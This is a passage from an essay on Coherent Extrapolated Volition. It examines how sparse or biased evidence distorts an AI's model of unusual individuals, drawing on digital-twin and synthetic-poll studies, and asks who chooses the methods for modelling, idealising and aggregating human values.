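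## Whose data the model is built from

The AI needs evidence about Fred to model him as an individual, and it may have almost none. It still has to include him in the aggregate, so it starts with an estimate based on other people, which statisticians call a *prior*, and adjusts it as evidence about Fred comes in. An AI will usually take its prior from people who have left plenty of evidence, because it could learn what humans tend to want from them.

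### What fills the gap

Suppose an AI is estimating whether Fred would favour outcome X or outcome Y, with a positive score for X and a negative score for Y. Well-documented people average +1, and the AI assumes that Fred comes from the same population, with a variance of 1. Fred's actual score is −1. Each observation of him is a noisy reading of that score, with a mean of −1 and a variance of 4.

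Under Bayes' rule, the AI weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The prior has precision 1 and $n$ observations together have precision $n/4$, so the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta}_n = \frac{1 \cdot (+1) + \frac{n}{4} \cdot (-1)}{1 + \frac{n}{4}} = \frac{4-n}{4+n}$$

| Observations of Fred | Estimate | Probability the AI assigns to Fred favouring Y |
|---|---|---|
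| 0 | +1 | 16% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | −0.5 | 84% |
| 36 | −0.8 | 99% |

(The table assumes that the readings average exactly −1. Real ones would scatter around it.)

When the AI has three observations of Fred, he is in the extrapolation base with full weight, but he is counted in favour of the outcome he opposes. On this question he would do better with no weight. Even after 36 observations, the AI underestimates the strength of his objection by a fifth, which matters in CEV because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones.

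Statisticians call the pull towards the prior *shrinkage*. If people vary as the AI assumes, blending three noisy readings with the prior produces smaller errors on average than trusting the readings alone. But the largest remaining errors fall on unusual people. With no data, the AI represents someone whose true value is +1 correctly but counts Fred as wanting the opposite of what he wants.

The damage also depends on how similar the AI assumes people are. If it assumes a variance of 1/4 instead of 1, the estimate becomes $(16-n)/(16+n)$, and it takes sixteen observations of Fred instead of four to bring the estimate down to zero. With no data, the AI would think there was only a 2% chance that he favours Y. Yudkowsky wants a young AI to hold off when spread is too high, but that precaution wouldn't help here, because the AI would find hardly any spread.

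If other islanders have talked to the AI and they average −1, the AI can start its estimate of Fred at −1 before he talks to it. A few participants from an unusual group can therefore improve the model of everyone else in it. An islander who disagrees with the others then has the problem Fred had before.

### Who leaves little evidence

The richest evidence Yudkowsky considers is a complete readout of someone's brain state, which nobody can take today. If taking one became possible, the people without a readout would include those who refused and those who lived far from a scanner.

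Data on behaviour is much easier to collect. Purchases, journeys, votes and clicks are evidence of what a person wants, but weaker evidence when the person has few options. Someone who can afford only one kind of food reveals little by buying it. Young children and prisoners also leave little evidence of this kind, because other people make so many of their choices. Behaviour reflects beliefs as well as desires, as Fred's request for box A did.

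Text separates the two better, since people can write down their reasons. But there is little text from people who cannot write, people whose languages are rarely used online, and people who keep their thoughts to themselves. Language models also learn from text. Someone from a community that writes very little therefore has little text in their own file, and the prior used to fill the gaps contains little from people like them.

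Interviews can reach people who never write, and they let people raise matters the interviewer hadn't thought of. They require time, trust and a common language. A baby or a person with advanced dementia can't give an interview, and nobody could interview an uncontacted tribe without ending its isolation.

For babies and some very ill people, the main evidence about what they want comes from relatives and carers, which leaves out anyone who has neither. These reports also reflect the reporter's own views. Suppose Fred's brother shares the majority's opinion and unconsciously shifts each report about Fred by 1.5 in that direction. His reports will average +0.5, and the more of them the AI collects, the more confident it will become that Fred favours X.

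### What two hours of conversation add

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a person's own account improves a model of them. The researchers first circulated the work as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and have since rerun it with a much newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5.

They recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, starting with their life story and going on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The participants then answered a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and the repeat showed how consistent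 their own answers were.

To simulate a participant, the researchers put information about that person into the model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. They left out the answer the model had to predict. Random guessing would be right 35% of the time on the General Social Survey.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
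| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, race, party and so on was barely more useful than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the participants' own accounts closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and the consistency of the participants' answers.

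A further comparison separates a person's own data from knowledge of other people. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the questions it would have to predict. It reached 62.2% when given only a person's demographics and 75.2% when given their interview and survey answers. A person's own answers therefore improve predictions a lot, even when the model has been trained on hundreds of other people's answers to the same question.

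The gain was greatest where we would expect shrinkage to cause problems. With demographics alone, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted education groups. With interviews and surveys, the gap fell to 2.7 points, no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answered for themselves. The gap by political ideology fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

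The simulations did much worse on the economic games. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave a mean error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulations built from both interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29, so two hours of conversation hadn't helped. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not capture how they act when money is involved, and that records of behaviour might help.

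People without a high school degree made up 2.3% of the sample, although the researchers had aimed for 10.6%. The study was entirely in English, and 28% of the people the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first round did not complete the second. After the team had designed the study and collected the data, three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of people.

### Twins on unfamiliar questions

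A second large study was much less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", language models prompted with everything known about a particular person. They used a panel of Americans who had each answered over 500 questions on subjects such as their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes on matters such as algorithmic hiring, privacy and misinformation, and put the same questions to the twins. In all, 1,784 people took part.

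They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who scored higher had twins who scored higher.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
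| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made almost no difference to accuracy. They improved the correlation, but 0.2 is still weak. Its square is 0.04, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

Twins' answers can correlate well with people's real answers and still be inaccurate, because they can put people in the right order but at the wrong levels. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 and 5 have the order right but miss both people by a point. For CEV, the level matters as much as the order. If Fred's value for X is −1 and a designer's is +1, a model that raises both by 1.5 still places Fred below the designer but wrongly counts him as a supporter of X.

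The researchers explain the twins' errors in the same terms as the worked example. They say the base language model acts as the prior, and the person's data don't move it far enough. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no information about the person (a distance of 0.175) than to the person's own answers (0.252). The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose political views were far from the centre.

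Park and colleagues repeated some of these tests on their own participants. Their demographic simulations showed the same fault, matching a generic simulation 75% of the time and the actual person only 61%. With interview and survey data, the simulations matched the person more often than the generic simulation, 73% of the time compared with 64%.

The two studies used different models and measures, so it is hard to say exactly why their results differ. The difference is probably partly because Park's team predicted survey answers largely from other survey answers and conversation on similar subjects, while Peng's team deliberately asked about new things. Park's participants were no more predictable in games than in surveys. A person's data seems to become less useful the further a question is from what the data covers. This is a problem for CEV, because almost nobody has left evidence about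 the questions it would put to their extrapolated selves.

Peng and colleagues found another distortion that bears directly on CEV, which is that the twins had too much knowledge. The twins gave correct answers where people made mistakes, and on unfamiliar tests they often failed to show the usual human biases. The researchers suggest thinking of them as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans", which sounds a little like an extrapolated volition. But in CEV the AI should add the extra knowledge when it idealises the person, after it has modelled them as they are. A model of Fred that already includes the diamond's location would fail to predict that he asks for box A. The AI could then neither check the model against Fred's behaviour nor tell how far the idealised Fred had moved from the real one.

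### When a whole group comes out wrong

Errors in modelling individuals might cancel out in a large population. Whether they do matters to pollsters, because a simulated poll would be cheaper than a real one. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared three of the center's American surveys with simulated versions.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how researchers built a twin for each of several thousand respondents. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the person's demographic details, answers to 71 earlier attitude questions, and a short commentary on the person written by another language model. The twin then answered the survey one question at a time and could see its earlier answers.

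Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and Republican leaners, 13.6 for Democrats and Democratic leaners, 15.1 for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults. Some of the error for smaller groups may come from sampling noise in the real survey, but noise can't explain much of the Republican figure, since Republicans are a large part of the sample. Both parties' errors exceed the overall error because some of them are in opposite directions and cancel out when the groups are combined, so an estimate for the whole population can be more accurate than the estimates for the groups within it.

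Many of the errors exaggerated a real tendency. In the simulation, 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, against 43% in reality. Ninety-five percent of simulated Republicans had a favourable view of Israel, against 58% of real ones. The simulation also often missed small minorities. Eleven percent of Americans thought abortion should be illegal in all cases, but none of the simulated respondents did. On nearly half the questions, at least one answer was chosen by no simulated respondents. In an extreme case reported in Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the simulated public thought China gained more than the United States from trade between them, against 42% of the real public.

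A minority view can be missing from the model even when the AI knows how many people hold it. If 11% of a group hold a view and the AI can't tell which members they are, the most likely answer for each member is that they don't hold it. An AI that records the most likely answer for everyone will record that nobody does. It could avoid this by giving each member an 11% chance of holding the view, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's notion of spread would require. The total would then be right, although the AI still wouldn't know who held the view. But the AI would first have to know the 11% figure, and it could learn that only from evidence about people in the group.

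The twins' answers also didn't change when people changed their minds. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the simulated figure was 46% both times. The twins were almost exactly right about Democrats, but they put Republican approval at 88% in both months, when it was actually 72% and then 69%. Data on someone who has since changed their mind is misleading, and the living person can correct it by saying so.

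Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) that such errors follow from how developers train language models. People seldom state their identity in what they write, so a model prompted to answer as a member of some group may draw on what outsiders have written about that group. Training also rewards the most probable continuation, which flattens the differences within a group. They compared four models with 3,200 people across sixteen demographic identities and found both effects. They also worry that prompting a model with a single identity implies that this identity determines a person's opinions.

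A system designed to predict groups may do better than one that imitates individuals and adds them up. Pew's researchers acknowledge that direct estimates of group totals are generally more accurate, and say they chose twins to see where the models went wrong. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a group-level system that uses no interviews or individual records. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers for its predictions to match the real distribution. The figure was 5.6% for predictions that assumed every group answered like its country as a whole. The system's advantage is real but small, and an average over many groups may hide large errors about the least typical ones.

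### Guessing for a patient

Doctors face a small version of this problem when a patient is unable to decide on treatment, and they usually ask a close relative what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed sixteen studies that put hypothetical cases to patients and, separately, to the people who would decide for them. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

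Trying harder to imagine the other person's point of view is unlikely to help much. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, reported 25 experiments in which people judged what others felt, thought or preferred. Telling them to take the other person's perspective did not make them more accurate overall, but asking the other person about their views before making the prediction did. This is a problem for Goodin's deliberation by imagination, because imagination rearranges what someone already knows about another person, and poor knowledge leads to a poor result.

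Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a statistical alternative to the family's guess, called a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various conditions. When a patient could not speak, a computer would predict their choice from the answers of people similar in age, sex, religion and other traits. Supporters point out that relatives are often wrong and find the decision distressing. Critics object that belonging to a demographic group is not a patient's reason for wanting or refusing a treatment. A 70-year-old churchgoer may refuse a ventilator because she watched her husband die on one, and a prediction based on her age and religion leaves out that reason even if it is correct.

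*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) responds to this objection by proposing a language model trained on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and on records of their earlier medical decisions. The model could then learn the story about the husband. Earp and colleagues expect it to be more accurate than the population version and closer to the patient's actual reasons.

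In the worked example's terms, the population predictor is the prior, and the personalised one adds observations. Park's results give some support to Earp's version, since participants' own accounts predicted their attitudes far better than demographics did. Peng's results are a reason for caution, because a decision about a ventilator may resemble nothing in the patient's emails. The personalised predictor would also work best for people who write a lot, and its predictions for others would be guesses based on people like them.

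Both versions are easier to test than CEV, because researchers can ask patients who are well enough to answer and compare their answers with the predictions. Both also stay closer to the person, since they concern what the person would choose with roughly their current values.

### Consent and refusal

A personalised predictor needs someone's private writing, which raises the question of consent. Park and colleagues spent over six months working out consent terms with their university's ethics board. They told participants that the team would build models to simulate how each participant might behave, that removing names would not guarantee anonymity, and that future models might infer more from the same interview. Participants can withdraw their data at any time in the 25 years after the study, and only academic researchers may use it.

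The builders of a CEV system could offer similar terms to people they can reach, but they couldn't get consent from a baby or an uncontacted tribe. Someone who agrees to a study of survey methods, or to a website's terms of service, also hasn't agreed to supply the evidence for a decision about humanity's future. Interviews also reveal things about people who haven't consented, such as a brother whose arrest a participant describes.

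A right to withhold data would protect Fred's privacy, but it wouldn't stop the AI from modelling him. The AI's estimate stays at +1 if he refuses to talk, and returns to +1 if he asks it to delete what it has. To avoid being modelled as an individual, he would have to leave the extrapolation base and lose his weight. Even then, the AI might consult a model of him when extrapolating someone else.

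Withholding some of the data may barely reduce a model's accuracy. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Choosing carefully what to hide might work better than random deletion, but models are good at inferring what people leave out. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student has probably also revealed that they have no supervisor at work.

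The burden of supplying data is also unequal. The AI will represent the typical person in the example correctly even if they keep everything private, but Fred has to give up 36 observations to bring the AI's estimate most of the way to his real view. People who differ most from the documented majority therefore have to reveal the most about themselves, and they may have good reasons not to trust whoever is asking.

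The builders could reduce the damage by treating refusal as evidence. If people who refuse to take part tend to oppose X, the AI should lower its estimate of each refuser's support for X. But to learn what refusers tend to think, it would need information about some of them from another source.

### Could a better system do without testimony?

The AI Yudkowsky has in mind would be far more capable than any of these models. It might understand human psychology so well that it could learn as much from a glance at Fred's fishing nets as a survey researcher learns from an hour of questions. In the worked example, each reading would then be less noisy. If the variance of a reading fell from 4 to 0.04, a single reading would move the estimate from +1 to −0.92, and Fred would hardly need to say anything.

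This is a good reply to the claim that the AI must always interview people before it can represent them, since a powerful enough system could manage with evidence other than testimony. But the AI still needs evidence. With no observations, its estimate is +1 however small the noise is, because it has nothing to interpret. A more capable system might start from a better prior, perhaps by working out how life on a small island affects people's values, but then it is using evidence about Fred's circumstances.

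Present results are limited evidence about such a system because they concern language models that imitate people's current answers, mostly in the United States. A much better system might succeed where models did poorly in 2025, and a good score on a social survey doesn't show that any system could predict Fred after fifty years of reflection.

Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the 500 answers didn't contain much information about the new questions. They tried several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of their set-ups raised the average correlation above 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers, together with up to 650 other people's responses to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. A more capable system might still extract more from the 500 answers than either method did.

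Another argument for modelling people without their testimony is that asking them can create preferences instead of revealing them. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people would often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. If a preference depends on how the researcher asks, it is hard to say what it was before anyone asked. An islander who has never heard of AI will have no opinion about it until a visitor explains it, and the explanation will shape that opinion. An AI that watched the islander without asking questions would avoid this influence.

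A person's simulated twin would still have to handle questions on which the person has no settled view. In Pew surveys that offered "not sure" as an answer, real respondents chose it about four times as often as their twins did. In CEV, a missing opinion should show up as spread. A twin that always gives an opinion hides that spread, and nobody asks the living person, who might have said "I don't know."

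## Who chooses the modelling method

Suppose the AI has complete evidence about Fred, including a record of his whole life and a scan of his brain, and can predict what he would do in any situation. It still needs a modelling method $f$, an idealising step $T$ and an aggregation rule $A$, and somebody has to choose all three.

In Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, the programmers try to pass the important choices back to humanity, but he concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Even kind programmers who include everyone affect the result by how they model people. They have less influence if the evidence, or people's own reflection, would push every competent team towards the same method.

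### Four readings of Fred

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the choice of $f$. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers their *reward function*, a score for how much they want each outcome. Most such methods assume that people choose the best option, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to work out two hidden things at once. One is the reward function $R$. The other is the *planner* $P$, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blind spots. Together they produce the person's *policy* $\pi$, a complete list of what they do in every situation:

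$$P(R) = \pi$$

The authors assume that the machine already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so further observation can't help it.

In the box example, Fred's policy is to ask for box A if he thinks the diamond is in A, and for box B if he thinks it is in B. The diamond scores +1 and an empty box scores −1. At least four accounts of Fred fit this policy. The last column shows which box a helper should give him when he asks for A but the diamond is in B.

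| Reading | What Fred wants | How he chooses | Box that serves him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | The diamond | Picks what he expects to score highest | B |
| Anti-rational | To avoid the diamond | Picks what he expects to score lowest | A |
| Empty | Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Either |
| Infallible | To make whatever request he makes | Picks what scores highest at once | A |

The anti-rational reading fits the observed behaviour because picking the lowest score on $-R$ is the same as picking the highest score on $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the observed behaviour.

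Telling Fred where the diamond is and watching him switch to B wouldn't show which of the four readings is right, because all of them predict the switch. The theorem therefore isn't a problem for CEV if the AI only needs to know which box an informed Fred would ask for, since it can read that from his policy without any theory of what he wants. The readings give different answers when $T$ changes something that no real situation would change, such as the quality of Fred's reasoning. If the AI repairs the anti-rational Fred's planner, for example, he asks for the empty box. Thinking faster and becoming a better person are both changes of this kind.

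A helper who can't tell whether Fred wants or dreads the diamond could toss a coin. Fred would then score 0 on average instead of a possible 1, a loss of 1. If the helper picks a box and gets it wrong, the loss is 2. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that no policy does better than the coin toss in general, because whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

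### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Nobody seriously thinks that Fred is trying to avoid the diamond. One natural reason to reject that reading is that it seems needlessly complicated, and scientists routinely prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with *Kolmogorov complexity*, a standard measure of simplicity defined as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Here $K$ denotes this length, and $c$ denotes the length of a short, fixed piece of code.

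Any explanation of Fred lets us reproduce his policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes only a little extra code. So $K(\pi) \le K(P,R) + c$. The empty reading consists of the policy and a note that Fred wants nothing, so its length is at most $K(\pi) + c$. Putting these together gives

$$K(\text{empty reading}) \le K(P,R) + 2c$$

for every explanation $(P,R)$ that fits. No explanation can be much shorter than the empty one. The infallible reading is almost as short, for the same reason. The anti-rational reading is about as long as the sensible one, since all it adds is two minus signs.

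The sensible reading may be much longer than the empty one. The paper cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and affected it more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and mistakes would have to quantify every such effect. Under the usual version of the simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability. If the sensible reading needed 100 more bits than the empty one, the AI would consider it $2^{100}$ times less likely, and no observation of Fred's behaviour could change that ratio.

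The paper only conjectures that the sensible reading is longer, because nobody has the formal definition of a sensible reading needed to prove it. But the case against simplicity holds even if the sensible and anti-rational readings are equally long, because simplicity then can't decide between them. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible reading of Fred is a single character, but they would need to know the sensible reading first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

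### Assumptions about people

People read one another's wants every day and usually agree. Anyone watching Fred would say that he wants the diamond and has guessed wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that behaviour and simplicity can't produce this agreement, so people must share further assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few modest ones, with enough data, would be sufficient. For example, the assumption that people usually try to get what they want already rules out the reading of Fred as anti-rational.

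This rules out strange readings better than it settles ordinary disagreements. Suppose Fred gives away half his catch every autumn and goes hungry every winter. Two designers both assume he is an ordinary person who sometimes makes mistakes. The first concludes he values generosity more than a full stomach, while the second thinks he wants to eat but gives in to his neighbours. If Fred still gives the fish away after a reminder about winter, the second designer can put that down to pressure too. When $T$ makes Fred better at resisting pressure, the first designer's Fred keeps giving, while the second designer's Fred starts to store fish.

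Designers from different places may also make different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions, which is a reason not to treat Fred's account of himself as final. An AI with complete data could predict what Fred would say if someone asked him whether his generosity was a mistake, but somebody must still decide how much weight to give his answer.

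A brain scan might seem to avoid the problem, since the theorem concerns behaviour and the AI could look at how Fred produces it. The paper also discusses this, using a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. One program for Alice estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she will probably win. Another estimates her chances from Bob's manner and calls if she will probably lose. Both programs call on this hand, but anyone who reads the code can see what each Alice wants.

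This works only if the parts of the program are labelled correctly. Brains don't have labels, so someone has to decide which activity in Fred's brain counts as a wish and which as an estimate, a habit or a passing mood. Good neuroscience might make many of these decisions easy. Cases like the fish would be hard, because a wish to be generous and a fear of the neighbours may involve much of the same activity.

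The brain may also not contain a finished set of wants to find. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines Clippy, a robot whose program has a slot containing the instruction to maximise paperclips. We could make Clippy cleverer and check that the slot stayed the same. In his view, humans have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, feelings and habits that idealisation is supposed to turn into coherent values. We therefore can't test an idealising step by asking whether it preserved the person's real values, because its output is what we were going to call their real values.

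### Choices inside the idealising step

Carlsmith criticises the theory that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of them would value it. His argument applies to CEV because $T$ requires the same kind of idealised person. He looks for a privileged way of idealising people, meaning one we could justify without relying on anybody's preferences about how to do it. He thinks the best candidate is to give the person full information.

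Full information corrects some errors. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew it was a simple robot without feelings. But facts alone don't tell people how to settle conflicts between things they want for their own sake. People can also become fully informed in many ways, so whoever designs $T$ has several choices to make.

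The order in which a person learns things can change the values he ends up with. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose Fred's concern for strangers is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The novel reduces anyone below 0.6 to 0 and leaves everyone else unchanged, while nursing a sick stranger adds 0.3. If Fred reads the novel first, he falls to 0 and ends at 0.3. If he nurses the stranger first, he rises to 0.8, and the novel then has no effect. Either way, he has had the same experiences and knows the same facts. The designers might leave the novel out, but a reader it had made an egoist would say that they had hidden the truth from him.

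A person with full information would need a mind far larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. This being can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a little like happiness. The present Carlsmith would be content with happy puppies, and he would get them only if $T$ stopped early enough, before it reached the version of him that wants the mirrors.

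Where to stop the extrapolation can also be a political question. Yudkowsky imagines that al-Qaeda's programmers would advise him to extrapolate to medium distance, because they believe that humanity would by then have seen the truth of Islam. They would only need to argue for a larger number of years, and the code wouldn't have to mention Islam.

The designers must decide which of a person's wishes about their own desires to honour. Carlsmith's Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail, and wishes that she didn't. Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred's hatred for Steve suggests that $T$ should remove Harriet's desire. Carlsmith asks why her wish about the desire should override it, since both are things she wants. Removing it seems obviously right because most of us dislike sadism. The same rule would also remove the pity of a soldier who is ashamed of it and wishes he were harder.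 If the designers keep the soldier's pity and remove Harriet's sadism, they are judging the desires themselves.

CEV is supposed to include the arguments and friendships through which people grow up together. Yudkowsky suggests that it might leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. To leave out the right ones, the designers need to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. One test is whether an influence would have worked whatever its message, as a drug or a hypnotic pattern might. Carlsmith points out that love of one's home town would fail this test, because most people would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The test also misses manipulation that works because of its message.

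The theorem about planners makes influence similarly difficult to interpret. When someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, the AI can conclude either that they now want the product or that the advertisement has overridden what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both accounts can fit the same behaviour.

A baby has no settled wish to become an adult. The expectation that it will grow up comes from its parents and its genes, so Yudkowsky worries that extrapolating only what is in the baby's mind might produce a kind of super-infant. He would give the extrapolated majority some influence over what happens to babies, though he admits that a later civilisation might condemn him for it.

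The last example also involves the aggregation rule, $A$. A reader, Christian Rovner, told Yudkowsky that he was uncomfortable with a majority having power over people who wanted only to run their own lives. He wanted a system in which each person's volition governs that person. Yudkowsky replied that humanity could move from a collective system to an individual one but could not move back, so caution favoured starting with the collective one. He also admitted that if libertarianism is correct, his choice is wrong. This is a reasonable argument about risk, but Yudkowsky made the decision. Rovner's extrapolated volition would have full weight in the system he objected to, and he could get a different system only if enough other volitions agreed after it was running.

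### Convergence and tolerance

These choices would matter little if they all produced the same result. Carlsmith accepts that they might, even if people read their books in different orders, but he offers no evidence either way.

His other reply is to tolerate some vagueness. Even if his possible idealised selves disagree about a great deal, hardly any of them want to eat as many bricks as possible or fill the universe with helium. He could treat their shared verdicts as good advice and leave the rest open. This suits CEV, because its AI is meant to act only where extrapolated volitions agree. Yudkowsky also denies that CEV would have any moral authority, so he needs only an idealisation that is good enough for what he calls emergency first aid, not a uniquely correct one.

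The designers could build this tolerance into the system by having the AI try many orders of experiences for Fred, rather than just one, and treat the differences between the results as spread. In the example with the novel, the AI would report that his extrapolated concern for strangers is either 0.3 or 0.8, and it would act only on conclusions that hold for both values. The designers could handle the reading of his generosity and the stopping point the same way.

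Requiring the methods to agree would greatly reduce the designers' power over questions like the paperclips, where almost any reasonable method gives the same answer. They would keep more power over other questions, because they still decide which methods count as reasonable. They may admit too few and exclude the ones that favour Fred's people. If they admit too many, the methods will agree on almost nothing and the AI will leave the world roughly as it is, which suits people who are comfortable now better than people who need help.

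### Letting people choose their own extrapolation

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the extrapolated population can revise the modelling method in each round of the iteration, so the programmers don't choose its final form. If the programmers give loyalty too much weight, for example, the population can correct this.

But the programmers' method produces the population that makes the correction. Yudkowsky acknowledges that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." The starting method must be precise enough for engineers to build and good enough to answer very hard questions. He adds that different satisfactory starting methods may lead to different stable methods.

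A small model shows how this could happen. Let $t$, between 0 and 1, be the weight that $T$ gives to loyalty to one's own people when it conflicts with concern for strangers. Suppose that a population extrapolated with weight $t$ would ask for the weight

$$g(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3$$

in the next round. Populations with $t$ below one half then ask for less loyalty than they were given, and populations above one half ask for more.

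| Round | Team that starts at 0.4 | Team that starts at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The two teams start with the same eight billion people and only a modest disagreement, but one team's final population cares nothing for group loyalty and the other's always puts it first. Each population approves of the method that produced it.

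With a different rule, the starting point would hardly matter. If the population asked for $g(t) = 0.35 + 0.5t$, every start would lead towards 0.7, and the gap between the two teams would shrink from 0.2 to about 0.003 in six rounds. Both rules are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to real human reflection. Anyone who hopes that iteration will correct the programmers assumes that people resemble the second rule on the questions that matter.

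The final population's approval of the method is weak evidence that the method was good. Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap". Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as the moment they understood what matters, and would choose it again.

Relying on people's present views about idealisation avoids the circle but creates other problems. A person may have no settled view on how to reflect, just as they may have none about what to do. Carlsmith also thinks that people can be wrong about which method to trust. Some would choose one that locked in their current beliefs before they had learned much. If we overrule them because their wiser selves wouldn't choose it, we are again using idealised views to choose the method of idealisation.

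Letting one trusted person define "wiser" doesn't help either. Suppose the programmers can't decide what the word should mean, so they ask the AI to extrapolate a thoughtful colleague and use her definition. The AI needs a definition of "wiser" to extrapolate her. If the programmers supply a poor one, they may get a poor one back and believe that a very wise person has endorsed it. They could instead ask the colleague as she is now, but then an ordinary living person is choosing the method for everyone.

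A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests taking small steps, with the people at each step approving the next. People could begin by removing obvious dangers and pressures, then let their slightly better-placed selves decide how to continue. Carlsmith agrees that it is reasonable to defer to this procedure. One advantage is that living people could understand and judge the early steps. But small steps can still take people far from where they started, as in both columns of the table. The commenter also warns that even the first steps involve values and can change the balance of power in a group.

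Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting methods and their stable results to see whether one obviously stands out. If several remain, each best by its own standard, he would accept any of them as long as people end up somewhere good to live. He adds that a bird singing outside the programmers' window might affect the distant future as much as their choices do.

The bird may have just as large an effect, but it can't choose what that effect is. People object to programmers having special influence because programmers could steer the result towards their own values. Yudkowsky offers to roll thirteen dice for one such choice, the random numbers that start the program. A team could also draw lots between starting methods, which would stop it from picking its favourite, but someone would still have to decide which methods to include.

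### Three tries

The programmers could gain much more control if they looked at the result and started again whenever they disliked it. Yudkowsky considers this when he asks what to do if most of humanity turns out to be selfish or cruel after extrapolation. He forbids the programmers to tinker with a running CEV but allows them to switch it off and try something else, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people.

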